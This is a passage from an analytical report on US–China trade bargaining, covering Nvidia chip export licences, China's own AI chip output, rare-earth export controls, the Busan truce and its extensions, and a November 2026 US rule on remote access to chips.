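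By then Beijing did not want the concession Washington was charging for, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to answer questions about security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. It sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025, so Washington's 15% share would be $7.5 million.

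In December 2025 Trump made a much better offer when he cleared sales of the H200, which does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. In January the Commerce Department issued a rule that let officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and a rival chip from the American company AMD qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell line does not.

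The government's share also rose, to 25%, and became an import tariff. The chips go from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff, and then to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 of these chips, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. In total, the approved chips would be enough for 44 clusters of 20,000, each able to train the trillion-parameter model of the earlier example in about three months. Brian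 Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the figures public by releasing the licence records. His *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stressed that some of the buyers were on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number of approved chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Shipments then picked up. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. In November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

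### Whether China can do without the chips

Bessent attributed the few H200 orders to China's wish to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. The government does want that, but the explanation is misleading about Chinese companies, which seem to want H200s. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales, unless most of the chips were still unpaid for. Prices also suggest that demand was strong. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

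Washington also caused some of the shortage. In a statement carried by PBS News, an Nvidia spokesperson said the licensing process had taken more than half a year and approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Low shipments are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese companies wanted or how much Beijing refused.

Beijing's refusal has three possible explanations. China may already have a good outside option in its own chips. It may be giving up foreign chips now to build one. Or it may be feigning indifference to get a better offer.

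The first is hard to believe at those prices. Companies would not pay triple for an H200 if they had a good substitute, and Chinese chips are still neither good enough nor plentiful enough to be one. Huawei's current line, the Ascend 950, does about a thousand trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers by the company's own specification, half as many as the H200. Its successor, the Ascend 960, should double that, roughly matching the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022. Huawei originally planned the 960 for the end of 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the version for training models will come three quarters earlier.

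Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 in one cluster, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. However, DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors still do most of their training on Nvidia chips.

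This approach requires Huawei to make many chips, and it cannot make enough. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its best Ascend chip by 60% and blamed a shortage of components. American controls have cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest memory made by the three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so Huawei has begun to design its own memory.

Huawei does not publish its output, and nobody outside the industry knows how many AI chips China makes. Kessler, defending the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Neither the estimate nor the plan shows how many chips the factories produced. Even if Huawei met its plan, the faster chips that Washington had approved for sale to China by May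 would equal almost half of Huawei's 2026 output.

This uncertainty would also complicate a safety agreement. Nvidia's licensed sales leave a record of how many chips each buyer may have, as the congressional disclosure showed. As Chinese companies switch to Huawei, more of China's compute comes from chips that no foreign government has counted.

The second explanation, that Beijing is building an outside option, fits the evidence best. Beijing has not banned the H200 outright, and several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 of the chips. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training while urging them to run their models on Chinese processors. The report, cited by AsiaOne, put the likely total at under 200,000 chips. If Beijing is following this policy, it is importing foreign chips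 where Chinese ones are weakest and saving the rest of the market for Huawei and its domestic rivals.

Reuters reported in October 2026, however, that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card with a combined list price above $35 billion. If those cards arrive, Chinese companies will presumably run a good deal of AI on them, and Huawei will have fewer captive customers than Beijing seems to want. But the chips in Hong Kong show that an order doesn't guarantee delivery.

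It is harder to rule out that China is refusing H200s as a bargaining tactic. China does want looser restrictions on advanced chips, and a government hoping for Blackwells has a reason to seem uninterested in H200s. But Chinese companies are short of compute, and the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have as much computing power as 1.2 million of Huawei's current ones. A government that was only pretending to be uninterested would probably not give up that much. An American offer of Blackwells would be a better test. If Beijing let in hundreds of thousands of them, it had probably been holding out for better chips, but if it rationed them like the H200s, it cares more about independence.

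Either way, the refusal weakens one American threat, because Washington can hardly hurt China by withholding chips that Beijing is already blocking at the border. For leverage, it would have to rely on products China still wants and cannot easily make, such as Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment.

### The gaps in compute and in models

Camba wrote in January 2026 that the United States had about five times China's total computing power for training AI, according to public data on supercomputers. The figure is rough because operators do not disclose every system, Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose theirs, and a count by country misses the computing power they rent abroad. Smuggled chips matter less to the total. Camba cites an estimate that chips smuggled in during 2024 made up 6 to 10% of China's AI computing capacity.

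Camba cites another estimate that the leading American systems double in performance about every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would make up the fivefold gap and reach today's American level in about 21 months.

Chinese models are much closer than that. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Kimi scored 55 on a widely used index of model ability when Moonshot released it in October, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

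Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. These comparisons also leave out any models American companies have built but not released, though a Chinese company could likewise have a closed model better than Kimi.

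Even a lag of ten months would be much shorter than 21. This is partly because a country's total chip supply is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. A developer with a few tens of thousands of good chips can train a very strong model, even if the rest of the country has few. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because published methods spread quickly and developers can train a new model partly on the answers of an existing one. Benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers, but a chip shortage may mainly limit how many users a country can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run.

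The gap between US and Chinese models is a poor test of the export controls on its own, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute, The Cairo Review reports. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, so Clark had an interest in saying this. But his claim is reasonable, and a three-month lag in Chinese models does not refute it.

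### Does time strengthen the controls or wear them away?

Camba argues that US export controls grow stronger with time. American and allied companies control about 90% of the world's chip-making equipment, so China cannot easily buy what it needs to build advanced factories. American chips keep improving, so a limit that allows a fairly modern chip one year allows only an old one a few years later. Camba also argues that Chinese purchases of permitted chips help American companies pay for developing the next generation. That argument is weaker now, because it depends on China buying, and Nvidia's latest revenue forecast included no licensed sales there of the H200 or related chips.

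A Cairo Review essay from around the middle of 2025 argues that the controls are failing. It points to the strong models DeepSeek has released despite them and to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. It also estimates that the disruption has cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they would have spent on research. If that is right, the controls slow both American and Chinese progress, though the pace of Nvidia's new products shows little sign of this so far.

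Huawei's gains in China do not prove that the export controls have backfired. Huawei says that its chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), and Deng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate the market for AI servers. But Washington bans Nvidia's best chips and Beijing blocks most of the next best, so Huawei would gain market share even if its products had hardly improved.

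The growth rate of China's chip output would be much more informative, because in the model of countries A and B it determines whether the gap widens or narrows. A doubling time of nine months means growth of about 2.5 times a year. Huawei plans to release a new generation of chips roughly every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. To keep pace with that growth, it would also have to make about 26% more chips each year, and more than that to catch up. This is a demanding target for a company short of memory and factory capacity, but not an implausible one for an industry backed by the Chinese state.

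Without reliable output figures, prices are the best substitute. If Chinese supply were catching up with demand, Ascend chips would get cheaper and buyers would stop paying triple for H200s. Both prices rose steeply in 2026. Booming demand for AI explains part of the rise, but companies cannot yet get enough Chinese chips to meet that demand, so the evidence favours Camba's view for now.

So far, the leading Chinese developers have mainly used domestic chips to run models, which is easier than training them. If one of these developers trained a model as good as the best American ones entirely on Huawei chips, and others could repeat it, China would have the beginnings of a real outside option. The training version of the Ascend 960, due in 2027, may be the first Chinese chip to make such training practical on a large scale.

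## China's rare-earth restrictions and the 2025 truce

American chip controls take years to do most of their damage, but a cut in rare-earth supplies can stop a factory within weeks. China restricted those supplies twice in 2025, and the confrontation ended in the Busan truce. The threat of further restrictions should weaken as other countries build refineries and magnet plants, so Beijing has to judge how long it can hold out for better terms.

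### The April licences

In early April 2025 the United States announced a new 34% tariff on all Chinese goods. On 4 April China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covered their metals, alloys and oxides, as well as magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. The list concentrated on medium and heavy rare earths, which are scarcer and harder to replace, and left out neodymium, the main rare earth in most magnets.

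The rule also delayed magnets it did not cover. The metals-data company SMM (2025) explained that magnets with and without dysprosium share a customs code. Customs officers could hold a shipment while they questioned the exporter about its contents, and Chinese magnet makers told the research firm Adamas Intelligence that this was happening.

China's magnet exports halved in April and fell by more than half again in May, to 1,238 tonnes, according to GDN Online. That was 74% less than a year earlier. Shipments to the United States fell more steeply, from about 576 tonnes in March to 46 in May, according to Adamas Intelligence. American and European carmakers struggled to find magnets, and some cut output or briefly closed production lines, according to *Rare Earth Elements*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency. Yet China's total rare-earth exports rose 23% from April to May,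 as The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* noted. The licences had reduced exports of a few critical products without affecting most of the trade.

China gave up very little income by restricting exports. At about $50 a kilogram, the 530 tonnes of magnets missing from May's shipments to the United States would have sold for $26.5 million. By the IEA's conversion, they would have been enough for about 570,000 conventional cars, worth some $23 billion at $40,000 each. American carmakers lost far less than that, because they had stocks and many of the magnets would have gone into other products. But if even one in a hundred of those cars went unbuilt, carmakers would have lost more than eight times as much in sales as China did.

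### Geneva and London

Meanwhile, tariffs were hurting China. Its exports to the United States were 35%, or about $15 billion, lower in May than a year earlier, according to AP's *China says its exports to the US fell 35% in May* (2025). Chinese companies made up for much of this by selling elsewhere, and the country's total exports still rose 4.8%.

At talks in Geneva in mid-May, the two governments agreed to cut their tariffs on each other by 115 percentage points. The White House (2025) announced that China had also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. But China still required export licences, and magnet shipments to the United States fell 81% in May. Trump accused China of breaking the agreement, and Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to Chinese companies.

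The two sides met again in London in June and agreed a framework covering export controls on both chips and rare earths. Trump announced that China would supply magnets "up front", according to *China's rare earth exports slump in May as magnet sales curbed*. Beijing said only that it had issued a "certain number" of licences, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets plummet in May* (2025). RSIS's *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026) reports that China's total rare-earth exports were 5.7% lower than a year earlier in May but 60.3% higher in June. Some of that rebound probably came from exporters getting used to the paperwork. In July Washington lifted the software ban and decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again.

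China lost perhaps $180 million in magnet sales across all its customers in May compared with a year earlier. In return, it brought American export controls, which Washington usually treated as a security matter, into a trade negotiation.

### The affiliates rule and the October controls

The summer's calm ended on 29 September, when the US Commerce Department widened its Entity List restrictions. American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on this list, but a listed company could get round this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new affiliates rule applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a subsidiary if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%.

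The department estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters 245 licence applications, or about 20 a month (Federal Register, 2025). The number is small, but it does not include lost sales. Many exporters would presumably stop selling to a Chinese customer whose owners they could not identify.

On 9 October, China announced much wider controls, adding holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list. Holmium mattered most because, as the IEA points out, many magnet makers had been turning to it as a replacement for the elements restricted in April. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export a magnet, or a part containing one, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. An American company selling a $200 motor to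 Canada would need permission if the motor contained 30 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, which is 0.15% of its value.

The notice resembled American chip controls in several ways. Officials would normally refuse exports to foreign armed forces and to companies at least half owned by a firm on China's control lists. They would decide case by case on goods for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, a month after Trump and Xi were to meet. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, saw them as leverage for that meeting, which the start date makes plausible.

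The IEA estimates that if Beijing had enforced the October controls and refused every licence, countries outside China could have lost $6.5 trillion of production a year. The United States could have lost over $1.5 trillion of that, or at least $125 billion a month. This is close to a worst case, because it also counts the full price of every product that needs a magnet. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. At May's level of trade, that would have put at most about $29 billion of Chinese exports a month at risk. Neither government carried out its main threat, so the actual monthly cost to both was small.

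### What each side gave at Busan

The presidents met in Busan three weeks later. The terms below are the American version. They come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), except for the dropped tariff, which comes from TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025).

| China | United States |
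|---|---|
| Suspend the October controls | Suspend the affiliates rule for a year |
| Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Drop the threatened 100% tariff and keep other increases suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| Curb exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl | Cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points |
| End investigations of American chip companies and measures against shipping firms | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year |
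| Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 | |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | |

Bessent said that Washington was suspending the affiliates rule in return for the rare-earth suspension, according to Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions. The rule was a month old and the Chinese controls three weeks old, so the exchange roughly returned both countries to where they had been in mid-September. A government could reasonably conclude that it benefits from creating new restrictions before a summit, because it can then offer to suspend them.

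The tariff cut was a more tangible gain for China. A cut of ten percentage points on $29 billion of monthly exports would save $2.9 billion a month, shared between American importers and Chinese exporters. At $400 a tonne, the soybean purchases would be worth roughly $830 million a month from 2026, but they are a small concession because China needs the soybeans anyway.

The general licences are the most doubtful of the Chinese concessions. The White House said they amounted to removing the controls China had imposed since 2023. But according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting*, they were among the concessions that the American list added to the outcomes the two sides had announced together. China issued its first streamlined licences in December. Some accounts say the recipients included Ford's suppliers, while RSIS says they included Ford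 itself. The April licensing system is still in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes.

China therefore suspended the broad new controls it had threatened but kept the narrower ones that had already closed factories. In spring 2026, dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. That gap would have narrowed if the truce had restored normal supply.

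Both suspensions were temporary. Under the Commerce Department's suspension, the affiliates rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless officials acted. The two governments have since extended the truce. China announced on 9 November that it would extend its suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

### When to trade away a threat that weakens

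Suppose one country, the holder, supplies all of a mineral that another country needs. A one-year cutoff would cost the buyer 120 and would cost the holder 20 through lost sales and retaliation. Under the earlier formula for inside options, a credible threat of a cutoff improves the holder's bargain by half the difference between these costs, or 50.

The threat also gives the buyer a reason to build its own plants. Suppose that for a mineral that is fairly easy to replace, new plants meet 20% of the buyer's needs in year three and another 20% each year after that. For a mineral that is harder to replace, they meet 10% in year eight and another 10% each year after that. Eight years is about the average lead time the IEA gives for new rare-earth mines. The holder's cost stays at 20 to keep the arithmetic simple.

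| Years after the first cut | Value of the threat, easier mineral | Value of the threat, harder mineral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 38 | 50 |
| 4 | 26 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 32 |

By year six, the threat to withhold the easier mineral is almost worthless because a cut would hurt the holder nearly as much as the buyer. This is true even though the buyer still depends on the holder for a fifth of its needs.

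The holder could trade the threat for a lasting concession of equal value at the time, such as looser chip controls, or keep it to deter new restrictions. If that deterrence is worth 8 a year and the holder's discount factor is 0.90, waiting in year one is worth 8 + 0.90 × 50, or 53. Trading is worth 50, so the holder should wait. In year two, trading is still worth 50 but waiting is worth 8 + 0.90 × 38, or 42.2, so the holder should trade. With the harder mineral, it should trade in year seven, when waiting is worth 47.6.

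The holder should wait as long as a year of deterrence is worth more than what the holder loses that year to discounting and the threat's decline. In this example, the holder should trade immediately if deterrence is worth less than 5 a year. In practice, it should probably trade a little earlier than the table indicates, because a buyer that can see its new plants being built has good reason to stall until they open.

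A country whose threat is weakening is less patient than its usual discount rate implies, but it may find it hard to trade the threat away permanently. China can bring back licences at any time, and the United States can bring back the affiliates rule, so neither would concede much in return for a promise of permanent restraint. This commitment problem helps to explain why they exchanged one-year suspensions. Both have reason to keep looking for substitutes while the suspensions last.

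A country can also slow the decline of its leverage by using the threat sparingly. RSIS argues that Beijing has done this, tightening supply under American pressure and easing it after talks, because heavier use would speed up investment elsewhere. Events from April to November 2025 fit this account, although a government with no such plan might also have eased supply once it got some of what it wanted.

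### Japan after 2010

China's dispute with Japan is the best earlier test. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler, and China informally suspended rare-earth exports to Japan. The suspension was short, but it and Chinese export quotas helped push some prices up as much as tenfold. Japan released the captain that month, though it faced diplomatic pressure well beyond rare earths.

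Japan then responded roughly as the model predicts. Its government and companies found ways to use less of the rare earths, and helped finance Lynas, an Australian miner with a refinery in Malaysia. Japan's total demand for rare earths is now 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA. China also had to drop its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Camba treats the episode as evidence that such pressure creates competitors that later make it ineffective.

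The longer record is less favourable to that view. In 2024, fourteen years after the dispute, China still refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and made 94% of its permanent magnets, up from about 50% of magnets in 2005. Once Chinese supplies were cheap and plentiful again, most manufacturers went back to them, and newer producers struggled to compete. Molycorp, which then owned the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. In the model's terms, the buyer started to build plants and then stopped when the pressure ended.

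Japan is still exposed. In January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses, and its list of such goods includes rare earths. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82% in the first half of the year, according to a headline in Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making Japan look dependent. Even so, a fall anywhere near that size would mean that sixteen years of effort had not ended Japan's dependence on China for heavy rare earths.

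### How soon other countries could replace Chinese supply

American policy now addresses the risk that ruined Molycorp. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, the current owner of Mountain Pass, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium, almost twice the market price. If the price is $60, the government pays the company the other $50, which makes it harder for cheap Chinese exports to drive it out of business. However, neodymium and praseodymium are light rare earths, and China's April licence requirements cover heavier ones.

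The IEA found that mineral refining generally became more concentrated in 2025, with rare earths the main exception because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. Lynas plans to add new mine supply and a magnet facility in the United States, according to *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals* (Smith, 2026). But *Billions in US-funded rare earths are Asia-bound* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that American-backed producers sell much of their output to Japan and South Korea because the United States has too few magnet plants. These sales still make American allies less dependent on China, and some of the magnets made in Japan and South Korea may come back to American factories.

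Magnet making is the slowest stage to expand. Existing producers outside China and Myanmar meet about 45% of local demand for mined magnet rare earths, 20% for refined ones and 14% for magnets. That demand should reach roughly 60,000 tonnes by 2035. If every announced project opened on time, refineries outside China would supply less than two-thirds of it, and magnet plants about 30%.

Heavy rare earths are harder to replace than light ones. China and Myanmar mine about 83% of the heavy magnet elements, and separating them can take up to forty times as many stages. Manufacturers can reduce how much they need by heating a finished magnet so that dysprosium or terbium seeps between its crystal grains. But the IEA knows of only one supplier of the equipment outside China, and it reportedly charges more than ten times as much as Chinese suppliers. In August 2026 a large Japanese magnet maker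 approved terbium oxide from a mill in Utah (Arnoldi 2026, *US rare earths producer Energy Fuels' terbium meets Japanese magnet maker qualification*). The approval is useful evidence that an American company can make material of the right quality, but little evidence that it can make enough.

The cost of developing other suppliers should be manageable. The IEA estimates that countries outside China need to invest about $60 billion over ten years, and that if rare-earth prices tripled, the cost of a car would rise by only 0.1%. But each carmaker saves money by buying the cheapest magnets, while the whole economy benefits from having another supplier. Governments therefore have to pay for the extra capacity or require manufacturers to use it.

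### How long the threat lasts for each material

Camba calls rare earths a single-use weapon and argues that American chip controls will outlast them. The figures support this for some materials but not others. The dates below are rough estimates based on the projects announced so far, assuming few long delays.

| Material | Main limit on other suppliers | When China's leverage probably fades |
|---|---|---|
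| Refined neodymium and praseodymium | Cost and refining capacity | Early 2030s |
| Refined dysprosium and terbium | Few mines, difficult separation | Mid-2030s or later |
| Finished magnets | Too few plants, scarce equipment and skills | After 2035 |

Camba is probably right about light rare earths, because existing producers can expand and the American price floor makes another collapse like Molycorp's less likely. He accepts that heavy rare earths will take longer, and expects the new projects to reduce China's advantage only by the early 2030s. Hsiao (2026), in *Controlled scarcity*, gives more weight to the remaining dependence and argues that China has tightened its control over the materials that matter most for defence and high-performance motors.

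Camba also argues that export bans hurt China's own manufacturers by making rare earths scarcer at home. His example is a 40% rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025, but the April licences did not cover that material. Dysprosium and terbium, which the licences did cover, have been far cheaper in China than in Europe, as one would expect when material that would have been exported stays at home. The lower prices give Chinese magnet makers an advantage over foreign ones.

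Whether US chip controls provide leverage for longer than China's magnet restrictions depends on China's chip output. If output grows fast enough, China could reduce its dependence on American chips before the United States and its allies can make enough magnets. If memory shortages hold output back into the late 2030s, Camba would be right about magnets too. Either way, neither country is likely to escape its dependence during the current round of talks, which the two governments have extended by a year or less at a time.

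A stockpile could change the balance sooner. The Pentagon's supplies would keep some defence production going for several months, and Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, Camba reports. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. With a year's stock, the buyer in the worked example would lose almost nothing in the first year of a cut, while the holder would still lose 20. China can slow stockpiling by licensing only what foreign factories need at the time. But if it saw large stockpiles building up anyway, it would have good reason to trade away its threat years before the new mines opened.

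## The truce extensions and the chip rule of November 2026

The main suspensions agreed at Busan were due to lapse on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended them by only two months. On 16 November, a week after China published its part of the extension, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips in other countries. China said the limits went against what the two presidents had agreed, but eight days later it extended another of its own suspensions.

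### The two-month extension

On 23 September, after meeting He Lifeng, Bessent announced 10 January as the new deadline. Bessent said they had explored a "bigger deal", but he did not promise one by January and said Washington was also open to continuing the existing arrangement, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*. China's Commerce Ministry said the extra time would let both sides review how the arrangement was working and consider what to do next, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

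The September summit produced some smaller proposals. Each side would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. China's cuts would apply mostly to farm products such as corn, wheat, dairy and meat, which should help it meet its pledge to buy $17 billion of American farm products a year. China also agreed to import American coal in 2027 and 2028, in amounts equal to roughly 2% of its annual coal imports. By 10 November the two governments had not finalised the tariff cuts, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

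Under the extension, China keeps a 10% tariff on American goods and suspends a further 24%. It also continues to suspend the October 2025 rare-earth controls, special port fees for American-linked ships, and measures against American companies it had blacklisted.

### What short renewals do

A short renewal limits how much a government can lose by trusting the other side. Suppose China loses 3 units a month by keeping a suspension in place after Washington stops honouring the truce. It would lose at most 6 units if the suspension had two months left, but could lose 36 if it had a year left. China could end the suspension early, but it would then take the blame for breaking the truce. When a suspension lapses, the old restrictions return without anyone announcing new ones, so a threat to let it lapse is easy to carry out and easy to believe.

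Frequent renewals also create more chances for the truce to collapse. If each renewal has a 2% chance of failing, the annual risk of collapse is 2% with yearly renewals and about 11% with renewals every two months. As in the earlier example, this shared risk reduces the advantage of the more patient side. Short renewals also hurt companies. A carmaker that cannot count on magnets beyond January has good reason to pay more for another supplier, which gradually weakens China's threat.

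Deadlines tend to delay agreement until the last moment. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented this in several experiments in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Pairs of volunteers had around ten minutes to agree by computer how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each with a 1% chance of winning its holder a cash prize. Both players got nothing if time ran out. About 5% of the agreements would have come in the last 30 seconds at a steady pace, but the actual share was several times higher. Many pairs settled with only seconds left, and some missed the deadline. Changes to the prizes, or to what the players knew about them, affected the terms of the agreements more than their timing.

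Waiting that long can make sense. Suppose a government loses 1 point for each month of delay, and each month there is a 10% chance that the other side offers a concession worth 15 points. The expected gain from waiting a month is 1.5 points, which exceeds the loss of 1, so the government waits. In the last month before the deadline, waiting also risks a breakdown in the talks. If missing the deadline brings a 20% chance of a breakdown that would set the government back 20 points, the expected loss from waiting rises to 5 points and the government should settle.

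Unlike the players in the laboratory, governments can move their deadline. If both expect another extension, the chance of a breakdown might be only 2%. A government then loses 1.4 by waiting, still less than the 1.5 it gains, so it keeps waiting. The United States and China moved their November deadline almost seven weeks before it arrived, so it probably put little pressure on either of them. When both sides expect an extension, they have little incentive to finish negotiating but still face most of the uncertainty of a short truce.

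### What the November rule covers

Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could legally rent them abroad. For example, a cloud company would install the chips in Malaysia, and its Chinese customers would use them over the internet. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that providing computing power in this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows this exception by regulating the chips that go into the data centre.

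Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on the scale the department uses to score single chips. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. That many chips would take more than six years to train the trillion-parameter model of the earlier example. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between linked sites.

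The rule leaves officials a good deal of discretion because they will consider applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The bureau, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. Chinese internet companies can therefore go on renting chips abroad for part of their business.

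Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Trade statistics show why Malaysia is on the list. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

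Another part of the rule affects Chinese companies that design advanced chips and pay foreign factories to make them. The factories already had to presume that such chips were restricted, and the designers now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

| Part of the rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments to data centres that serve Chinese companies | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for shipments to the five countries | From 19 November 2026 |
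| Tighter checks by chip factories | From 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way | 30 days' grace for those that qualify |
| Licences for data centres that already served Chinese companies | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Public comments, after which the bureau may revise the rule | Until 19 January 2027 |

Data centres with Chinese customers therefore do not need a licence until more than five weeks after the truce expires. When the two governments decide in January whether to renew the truce, they may still not know how many of these data centres will have to stop.

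The Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and is Washington's main negotiator with China, so Beijing can hardly dismiss the rule as the work of officials outside the talks.

The rule may also have been a threat that Washington had been saving. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested that the United States might have left cloud computing unregulated partly to keep leverage for later. Washington announced the rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, much as both governments had created new restrictions before the Busan summit, but this time neither side suspended anything in exchange. The United States can still bargain by granting or refusing licences under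 the rule, and could do so quietly.

### How much compute is at stake

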